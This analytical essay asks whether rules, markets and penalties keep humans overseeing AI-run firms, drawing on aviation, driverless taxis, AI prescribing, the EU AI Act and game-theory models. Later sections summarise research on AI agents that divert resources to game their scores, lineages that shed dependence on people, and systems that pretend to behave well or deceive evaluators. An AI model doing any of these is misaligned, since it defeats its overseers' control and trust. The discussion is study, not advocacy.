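An oversight rule that requires human review makes a firm keep its reviewer, however much she costs and however few mistakes she catches, whereas liability law lets the firm dismiss her if it is willing to pay for the resulting mistakes.

In the earlier claims example, even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would have dismissed its reviewer once the software improved. An oversight rule would make the firm keep her, and since its competitors would have to keep theirs, it would lose no customers by complying. The rule would apply even if the software did better alone than with her help.

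When a rule requires a person to approve decisions, firms can still compete by spending less on that person's review. If an insurance adjuster costs $40 an hour, a six-minute review of a claim costs $4 and a nine-second review costs 10 cents. If the law requires only her approval, a firm that gives her nine seconds instead of six minutes saves $3.90 per claim and still formally complies. Competition can therefore lead firms to keep the reviewer but cut most of her work.

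### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines compete hard on price, yet US and European rules still require at least two pilots on every large airliner. Many airliners also carried a flight engineer until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new models safely.

Aircraft manufacturers now want one pilot to fly the cruise while the other sleeps. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. It also studied flights with only one pilot on board. African Pilot reports that the study, published in June 2025, found that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the sleeping-pilot arrangement. EASA paused the work until there is more research and new technology, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025).

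Airlines would gain most from an end to the two-pilot rule on long flights, which carry extra pilots so that crews can rest. But the rule costs passengers little. If a second pilot costs $200 per flying hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, each passenger pays about $1.33 an hour. An airline that could fly with one pilot while its rivals could not would have a small but useful advantage.

Pilots' unions defend the rule. Cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers have joined their campaign through the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF). The ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Airport Technology reports that union opposition influenced EASA's decision. The unions have jobs to protect, but the study's technical finding was also reason enough to stop.

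The rule may also delay the technology that could make it unnecessary. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois suggests that without regulators' support, projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly, which develops advanced cockpit automation, may stay at the research stage for years.

An airline would struggle to break the two-pilot rule secretly because dozens of employees would notice the empty seat, and it could lose its operating certificate. Fewer people would notice on a private jet. In 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly some Cessna Citation jets that legally need two. It had no data showing that this was less safe, and it wanted to reduce operators' costs. It later let training companies hold the exemptions and endorse pilots under them. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot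 Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the arrangement in September, citing safety concerns and "widespread non-compliance" with the exemptions.

Two operators' groups asked for the data behind the decision to end single-pilot exemptions for legacy Citation jets (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Within a month, the FAA's head supported exploring another way for single pilots to fly these jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

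### Taxis without drivers

California allows driverless taxis, but companies need permits to run them and to charge passengers. They must also keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator, so the state has in effect replaced a driver in every car with remote operators who step in only when needed.

The state can withdraw the permits. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the next year.

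Some cities want to require a person in driverless cars. Minneapolis council members proposed requiring a human monitor in each one, citing safety and the possible loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026)). Companies would have had to pay the monitors at least the minimum wage. At $16 an hour and two rides an hour, a monitor would add $8 to the cost of each ride, eliminating much of the saving from not having a driver. The council passed the rule, but the mayor vetoed it. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports that the council failed to override the veto in October.

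Drivers did better in Massachusetts. The governor had planned to legalise driverless taxi services through an economic development bill, but dropped the clause after objections from labour groups, including a union that represents over 70,000 app drivers. The decision became public only in November (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). The union only had to stop a new law, which was easier than passing one, as the Minneapolis council members had to do. Drivers' unions have since testified against driverless cars in the Massachusetts city of Cambridge (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

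### Doctors, lawyers and their licences

US law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. Utah has made an exception for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Each renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of the company's doctors. Patients also save time, especially in rural areas, since all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

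A 2024 state law lets Utah waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. Under this law, Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. The AI may not renew controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. Human review decreases in three phases. Doctors approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a pharmacy receives them, then check the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI handles routine cases alone and refers difficult ones to a doctor, and a random sample of its decisions is checked.

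Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September, or about two a day. In 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of Utah's AI office thinks the system has been too cautious and often refers uncontroversial cases to doctors.

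In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the programme only after the launch (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused the next day, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The state can cancel the pilot at any time and receives monthly reports, but Doctronic supplies most of the data in them.

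Under the agreement, a prescription can also carry a doctor's name without any human reviewing it. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled, as long as she does not deal with the patient directly. Her position is then much like that of a nominee director, who is listed as a director of a company she does not run.

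The exception is growing. In October, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, two doctors approve each prescription. For up to 500 more, one doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check a 10% sample and any case with a side effect. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that moving to each later stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, while legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

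Lawyers have kept more of their control. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it, even if AI wrote it. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. Judges and opposing lawyers read these documents and have a reason to find the mistakes.

In 2025, the regulator of solicitors in England authorised Garfield, a law firm built around AI that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. The client has to approve each step, the software may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable. A regulator can therefore let AI do most of a firm's work while still holding a person responsible for it.

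### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Airline, taxi and prescription rules each cover one industry, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers many. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. Firms that use such a system must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not paying a claim for spoiled food.

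For most of these uses, a person does not have to approve each decision. A bank could probably comply by having staff review only unusual cases, if they understood the system and could overrule it. The main exception is certain uses of biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Firms do not have to comply yet. The EU has moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason is that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated) notes that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

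Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay. The oversight duty itself has not changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and calls the EU's amendments "more cosmetic than real".

Checking compliance will be difficult. Most developers of the listed systems will assess their own products, though national authorities can investigate them. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether anyone would press it in time takes much more work. Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and an employee who oversees 10,000 in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each.

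### Approval in name only

Health insurance shows that a rule requiring human review may produce very little of it. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas six minutes per claim would have taken 30,000 hours. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine care.

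Courts sometimes check whether a person really reviewed a decision. EU data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and in 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied it to Uber's decisions to ban some drivers. The court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to sue to get this finding, and a customer who receives an ordinary refusal letter cannot tell how long anyone spent on her case.

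Regulators can instead limit how much work each reviewer does. In the 1980s, some US laboratories rushed technicians through cervical smear tests, and the technicians missed cancers. Federal rules now allow a technician to examine at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours, which leaves nearly five minutes for each. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that seemed normal. An insurance regulator could set similar limits for adjusters and check compliance using the times at which claims were opened and approved.

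### Why some rules last

| Rule | Can outsiders see a violation? | Firms to check | Main defenders | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in airliners | Yes | Few and large | Pilots' and transport unions | Has held |
| Two pilots in some Citation jets | Rarely | Many small operators | The FAA, since 2026 | Exemptions for 42 years, now withdrawn |
| A driver in every taxi | Yes | Few AI companies | Drivers' unions | Gone in California, kept in Massachusetts |
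| A doctor for prescription renewals | Only from records | Many clinics, few AI companies | Medical boards and associations | Loosened in Utah |
| A doctor for refusing health claims | Rarely | Few and large | Doctors and patients | A formality at Cigna, if the reports are right |
| Article 14 | Rarely | Many | No single profession | Postponed |

A regulator can enforce a rule more easily when violations are visible, few firms need checking and each can lose its licence, but legislators can still change the rule. California had only a few companies to supervise and could see when a car had no driver, but it had chosen to allow driverless cars. A rule's political survival depends more on whether it has organised defenders and whether they can block an exception or only object to it. Utah's doctors are organised, but their licensing board could only advise.

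It also matters whether regulators require proof of safety before they relax a rule. EASA would not relax the two-pilot rule until someone showed that smaller crews were as safe. Utah let Doctronic start under supervision and collect the evidence while it operated. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills first. Utah's approach produces evidence sooner, but by the time the results arrive, the company has customers who would object to losing the service.

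A rule requiring insurers to have a person approve every claim refusal would have some of these advantages, since insurers are licensed and fairly few. But customers could not see whether the adjuster had read the file, and adjusters have no equivalent of the pilots' unions. Without workload limits or regular audits, adjusters would probably end up signing refusals without reviewing them.

### When the required person adds no safety

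The best argument against oversight rules is that the person they require may add cost without adding safety. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that the safety driver at the wheel had been looking at her phone. A minimum-wage monitor who watches a car drive itself correctly for months could easily become just as inattentive. Waymo's own studies report far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. If they are right, a rule that makes driverless taxis too expensive to run would cause injuries, because people would ride with human drivers instead.

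Required review can also harm patients, since someone who cannot get an appointment may stop taking her blood pressure medicine. Doctronic also argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so its service should be compared with a busy doctor who signs quickly rather than a careful one. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told Perrone that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears.

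Defenders of these rules can answer that average results are weak evidence about rare emergencies. If a pilot became unable to fly on one flight in a million, that would happen about 35 times a year across the world's roughly 35 million airline flights, and in single-pilot aircraft the software would have to land unaided each time. A small trial cannot rule out such rare events. Even if none of 600 Nolla patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. This argument is strong for airliners, where a second pilot can take over and an accident may kill hundreds, but weaker for taxis, where a monitor may not react in time.

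Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, says he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months, so a prescription that was right before may no longer be. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, add that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A human reviewer who looked at those records would add safety. Giving the software access to them might add as much, so this argument supports human review only until the software has that access.

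The same researchers also argue that requiring a person makes it clear who is responsible. When a doctor renews the wrong medicine, the patient can complain about a named professional with a licence and malpractice insurance. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms for patients cap damages and require individual arbitration.

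This is a good reason to make somebody accountable for each system, but not to make her approve every decision. A named doctor could be accountable for 100,000 renewals she never saw, provided she could inspect the system, change its limits and switch it off. Such a rule would be cheaper than individual review and less likely to become a formality, because the doctor would risk her own licence if the system failed. It would also let autonomous firms compete with almost no staff.

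## Whether the protective conditions last without enforcement

An oversight rule protects human-directed firms as long as a government enforces it. Their other protections depend on customers, insurers and technology, all of which change as firms compete. The table shows how competition usually affects each of the seven conditions that determine whether human-directed firms survive.

| Condition | What competition usually does to it |
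|---|---|
| Cost gap | Widens it, because suppliers cut the price of computing but not of human time |
| Strength of competition | Increases it, because vendors sell autonomy as a finished product and new rivals can enter cheaply |
| Speed | Makes it matter more, because each fast seller shortens the wait that customers accept |
| Checking | Improves the tools but not the people, because no firm gains from training reviewers whom its rivals can hire |
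| Liability | Weakens it, because firms with few assets undercut those that could pay for a disaster |
| Legal capacity | Changes little for firms with owners, though registries that compete for fees make ownerless companies easier to form |
| Regulation | Pulls both ways, because firms that would save money seek exceptions and professions that would lose work resist them |

Checking is the only protective condition that regularly improves, and better checking tools help autonomous firms as much as human-directed ones. The other conditions protect human-directed firms only if somebody penalises rivals that drop oversight.

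### The oversight game

Suppose two contractors each handle a million insurance claims a year with the improved software from the earlier cost comparison. A contractor that dismisses its reviewers saves $2.50 per claim, or $2.5 million a year, even if it pays for all the harm to claimants. But each contractor that does so makes insurers trust outside contractors less, which costs both contractors $2 million a year each. If both keep their reviewers, each earns $5 million a year.

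| What this firm does | Its profit if the rival keeps reviewers | Its profit if the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its reviewers | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Drops them, with no penalty | $5.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Drops them and always loses another $1 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Drops them and loses another $1 million only while the rival keeps its own | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |

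With no penalty, each firm earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop them, and each earns $3.5 million instead of the $5 million it earned before. A single contractor handling all two million claims would save $5 million by dropping review but lose $8 million in trust, so it would keep its reviewers. With twenty contractors, each would bear only $200,000 of the $4 million of damage it caused, so dropping review would raise its profit by $2.3 million, compared with $0.5 million with two.

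If customers or insurers always take $1 million from a firm that drops review, both of the original firms do better by keeping review, so restraint lasts without a regulator.

In the last row, a firm is penalised for dropping review only while its rival keeps its reviewers. This leaves two stable outcomes, one in which both firms keep their reviewers and one in which both drop them. Liability for negligence and the blame that managers fear both work partly this way, since they weaken as dropping review becomes common. A brief price war that pushed one firm into dropping review could therefore end review at both firms permanently.

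Firms that compete year after year can also restrain each other. If each of two contractors threatens to drop review permanently once the other does, the first to drop it gains $0.5 million that year and loses $1.5 million in every later year. Dropping review first is then profitable only for a firm that values next year's profit at less than a quarter of this year's. But the threat works only if each firm can tell when the other has dropped review, and it does not deter a newcomer with no profits to protect. Among twenty firms, the threat is also hard to believe, because nineteen would have to abandon review to punish one.

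### Whether prices can restrain AI agents

Market prices might limit the damage even after firms have delegated their work. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that have handed computing capacity to AI agents and cannot directly control how the agents use it. An agent can do useful work or divert capacity to an unauthorised task that raises its own score. For example, a software agent might concentrate on passing tests instead of writing code that does what the firm needs. From a total capacity *A*, the agent chooses the diverted amount *b* that maximises

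*m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

Here *m* is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep, ψ is the weight the agent gives to its score, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the reward for further diversion falls.

Prices restrain the agent through wages. When agents across the economy divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agent also cares about profit, it has a reason to divert less.

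Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm at once, such as a disruption that spreads through shared systems. The loss destroys income but does not affect the agent's score. As the loss becomes more likely, *m* falls, useful work becomes less attractive to the agent, and the agent diverts more.

In Pinter's worked example, these forces balance when agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The low and high levels are stable because small errors in what agents expect of one another shrink there, while at the middle level they grow. The same firms with the same software could therefore end up with agents that do almost entirely useful work or very little of it. The example is deliberately extreme, since the shared loss destroys 99% of output. Even at 3% diversion, that loss has a probability of about 14% in the model.

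The two stable outcomes coexist only while ψ is between about 0.0167 and 0.0272. Pinter does not model how an economy moves from one to the other. But if an economy tends to stay where it is, high diversion would be much easier to prevent than to reverse, because once ψ rose above 0.0272 and pushed the economy into high diversion, ψ would have to fall by almost 40%, to about 0.0167, to bring it back.

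Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which lowers ψ. Verification is the model's closest equivalent to human oversight, but more of it does not always make people better off. When all firms verify more, they produce more, compete for the same workers and push up wages. This makes useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the effect of the extra verification. Without shared risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. With shared risk, extra verification also prevents losses, so it can either raise or lower welfare overall.

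Welfare rises if all firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Useful output hardly changes at first, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity, and agents divert less. The shared risk falls, which gives agents a further reason to do useful work. In this version of the oversight game, which has a very large number of players, no firm has a reason to make the shift alone, because each has already chosen the mix that suits it best and its own agents barely affect the shared risk.

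To judge which outcome is more realistic, Pinter asked four AI models three times each for plausible parameter values. All twelve central answers imply a single outcome, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a shared loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The low diversion comes mostly from these guessed values, not from the model that uses them. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which put the chance of a shared loss at about 68% and 83%.

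### Whether selection favours AI that benefits people

Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed, but those goals may change if the AI systems that earn the most also spread fastest. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when such selection favours systems that benefit people. In their model, a *lineage* is a family of AI copies that share a design. A copy can spend all its resources on making more copies, or it can spend a fraction *c* of them on serving people.

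Serving people is therefore a disadvantage in normal times, but it helps a lineage after a failure that hits every copy at once, such as a fault in their shared software. People then decide which copies to restore. If they favour copies that served them, a lineage that includes such copies recovers better than one that has none. Service can spread as a form of insurance even if no copy understands that it works this way.

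If people help only after failures, the share of copies serving people that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, *s* is how accurately people favour the copies that served them, and *h* is the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to the help people give.

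Suppose failures have a 2% chance and serving people takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people judge perfectly and the AI cannot restore itself, selection favours 20% of copies serving people. That share falls to about 15% if people judge with 95% accuracy, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86%. Even if people judge perfectly, the share also falls to zero once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

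Rewards in normal times work much better. If they make up for the resources a copy uses in providing service, selection favours service by every copy. At 90% accuracy, a bonus worth 12.5% of a copy's normal resources would be enough in this example. A market can provide such a bonus when customers can recognise good conduct and pay extra for it.

#### How both conditions erode

AI can become less dependent on people in two ways. First, a lineage can put resources into restoring itself. Once this takes fewer resources than service for the same protection, selection switches abruptly from service to self-restoration. Second, dependence can fade without any new technology. If the number of copies grows while the total amount of human help stays the same, each copy receives less help and gains less by serving people. Where AI can keep growing without people, service eventually disappears.

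Rewards can become less accurate over time because judging AI takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, people who don't judge it do better than those who do, because they get the same benefit without the effort. Even when judging brings some private benefit, it survives only if enough people already do it. Lo and Zhao describe this as selection over human generations, but customers could stop checking much sooner. An insurer that audits its claims contractor improves the contractor's work for every other client, and next year it could save the expense and rely on the other clients' audits.

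The outcome also depends on when failures happen to occur. One set of 1,000 simulations differed only in this timing. In 52% of them, the AI's conduct became good enough within ten human generations to sustain human growth. When failures were rare early on, the AI population sometimes grew too fast for service to become common.

Temporary strict control has little lasting effect. If serving people uses 5% of a copy's resources and brings no reward, the number of copies that do so falls relative to the others by about 5% in each AI generation, and by more than 90% after 50 generations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that a system's history can slow such a decline. In the paper's model, the more experience an agent has learned rules of conduct from, the more task-only training it takes to reverse that learning, in proportion, though the agent may break the rules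 before then.

#### Models with more and less human control

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), the source of the "mutant" machines described earlier, explains why prices fail to stop them. If buyers could see exactly how each machine behaves, they would pay less for mutants, and the mutants would die out. When information is even slightly imperfect, a machine that deviates very little gains a small advantage in reproduction. As the deviation gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks much faster than this advantage, so many small changes can go unpunished.

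*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes an economy without human control, in which AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and choose how much of it to give to people. Farmers that always share soon lose out to selfish ones, which use the beer to expand. Farmers that also refuse to trade with selfish ones last longer, but collapse once selfish farmers become common. The farmers that last longest share their beer and refuse to trade with selfish farmers only while they are a large majority themselves. A firm could copy them by promising to keep its reviewers, and to buy only from firms that keep theirs, as long as most of its industry does the same.

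All of these models assume that AI systems spread according to how well they reproduce. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, objects that people choose which systems to build and buy, much as breeders choose docile animals, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI. It accepts that selfish AI is a danger if AI reproduces without human supervision. The objection is convincing for today's AI models, because developers and customers decide which ones spread. It is less reassuring about autonomous firms, since customers can choose a cheap and obedient claims service that has no reviewers.

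### The growth that restraint might cost

Governments that restrain autonomy may also give up economic growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can completely replace workers and researchers and copy itself.

Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World's by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that figure. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be about 1.7 times as large.

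The estimate assumes that developers have solved the problem of making AI safe, that the transition causes no disruption, and that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, with each AI worker doing the work of one to ten people. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Tool World is also much stricter than human direction. It prevents AI from doing any job by itself, whereas a human-directed firm can automate most of its work and keep a few managers. Keeping those managers would probably give up only a small fraction of the growth that Sytsma estimates. Research might be an exception, because the largest gains in the model come when AI makes up at least 90% of researchers. A rule that made every experiment wait for a person could reduce growth much more than one that made every insurance refusal wait.

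Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output to justify delaying Agent World until 2045. Reaching it a year earlier would be worth about 60% of annual output. A government that believed these figures would have a strong reason to relax its rules before other countries did.

### How large a penalty has to be

A firm deciding whether to break a rule compares what it would save with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. The contractor in the oversight game saves $2.50 on each of a million claims, or $2.5 million a year. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $25 million if the chance of being caught is 10%, or $5 million if the chance is 50%.

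Fines, like damages, have little effect on firms with few assets. If the contractor owns only $5 million, a 10% chance of losing it all is an average loss of $500,000, so no fine can outweigh the $2.5 million it saves. Regulators would have to catch at least half of such firms to deter them.

Very large penalties can also encourage deception. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, good conduct reduces an AI system's growth by 10%, pretending to behave well reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge well-behaved systems one time in ten. Good conduct is then the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. If the penalty is smaller, openly selfish systems do better. If it is larger, well-behaved systems lose so much growth to mistaken penalties that pretending becomes the better strategy. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) similarly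 finds that selection favours deception if deceiving human evaluators helps a system to reproduce.

More accurate evaluation removes this problem. If evaluators make half as many mistakes, any penalty above about 11%, however large, makes good conduct the best strategy. The same is likely to hold for firms. A contractor that expects auditors to confuse careful review with careless review will spend its money on impressive records.

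### Insurance, audits, licences and agreements

*Mandatory insurance* removes the advantage that firms with few assets have, but it does not by itself keep people in charge. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would have no reason to require a human reviewer who costs more than the harm she prevents.

*Audits* raise the chance of catching a violation, so a smaller fine is enough to deter it. Suppose a contractor handles a million claims and skips the required review on 1% of them. An inspector who checks 300 claims at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At $50 per check, the audit costs $15,000, or 1.5 cents per claim handled. To recognise an unreviewed file, the inspector needs reliable records of who opened it and for how long. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should appoint the auditor.

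*Licences* put future profits at risk as well as present assets. If the contractor expects to earn $5 million a year for ten years, its licence is worth $50 million, ignoring interest. A 10% chance of losing it costs $5 million on average, twice what the firm saves in a year by breaking the rule. The threat of losing a licence works even on a firm that owns little, but not on one that plans to close next year. It is also less believable against an insurer with two million customers, because they would all need another insurer. The rule requiring two airline pilots, one of the durable oversight rules described earlier, applies to firms with valuable licences, and violations are easy to see.

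*International agreements* matter when firms can serve customers from abroad. Without an agreement, a country that requires reviewers may lose business to one that does not, just as an exchange would lose income from selling fast connections if it were the only one to adopt batch auctions. Countries can reduce this problem by applying their rules to every firm that serves their residents, wherever it is registered.

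Suppose a group of countries admits only firms that keep reviewers for all their customers. A contractor outside the group earns $5 per claim with reviewers and $7.50 without. It earns more by complying only if more than a third of its customers live in the group. If a fifth do, it earns more by dropping its reviewers and losing those customers. Like Chassang's farmers, the group can spread its rule only once it is large enough. The contractor would more readily accept a weaker rule that covered only the group's residents, because it could review their claims and let software handle the rest.

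### What voluntary restraint has achieved

Recent restraint by AI developers shows how little one company, or a few, can do without enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

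On that estimate, each week of delay at Anthropic gains the world less than half a day, because competitors can keep training and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic bears all the losses from waiting but shares the benefit with everyone else, as in the oversight game. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic if it prevents an accident with its own model, or if other developers also delay.

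Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Since all six take on similar costs, none falls far behind the others by complying. But the commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

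Some governments are adding legal requirements. Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

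New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would deter only violations that save the developer less than $100,000. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. At the same rate of detection, that would deter violations that save the company up to €30 million.

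These promises and laws concern the companies that develop AI, not the firms that use it. An insurer whose model has passed every audit can still dismiss its last human adjuster without breaking any of them. A developer could refuse to supply insurers that have no human reviewers, but those insurers could switch to another developer or run an open-weight model themselves.
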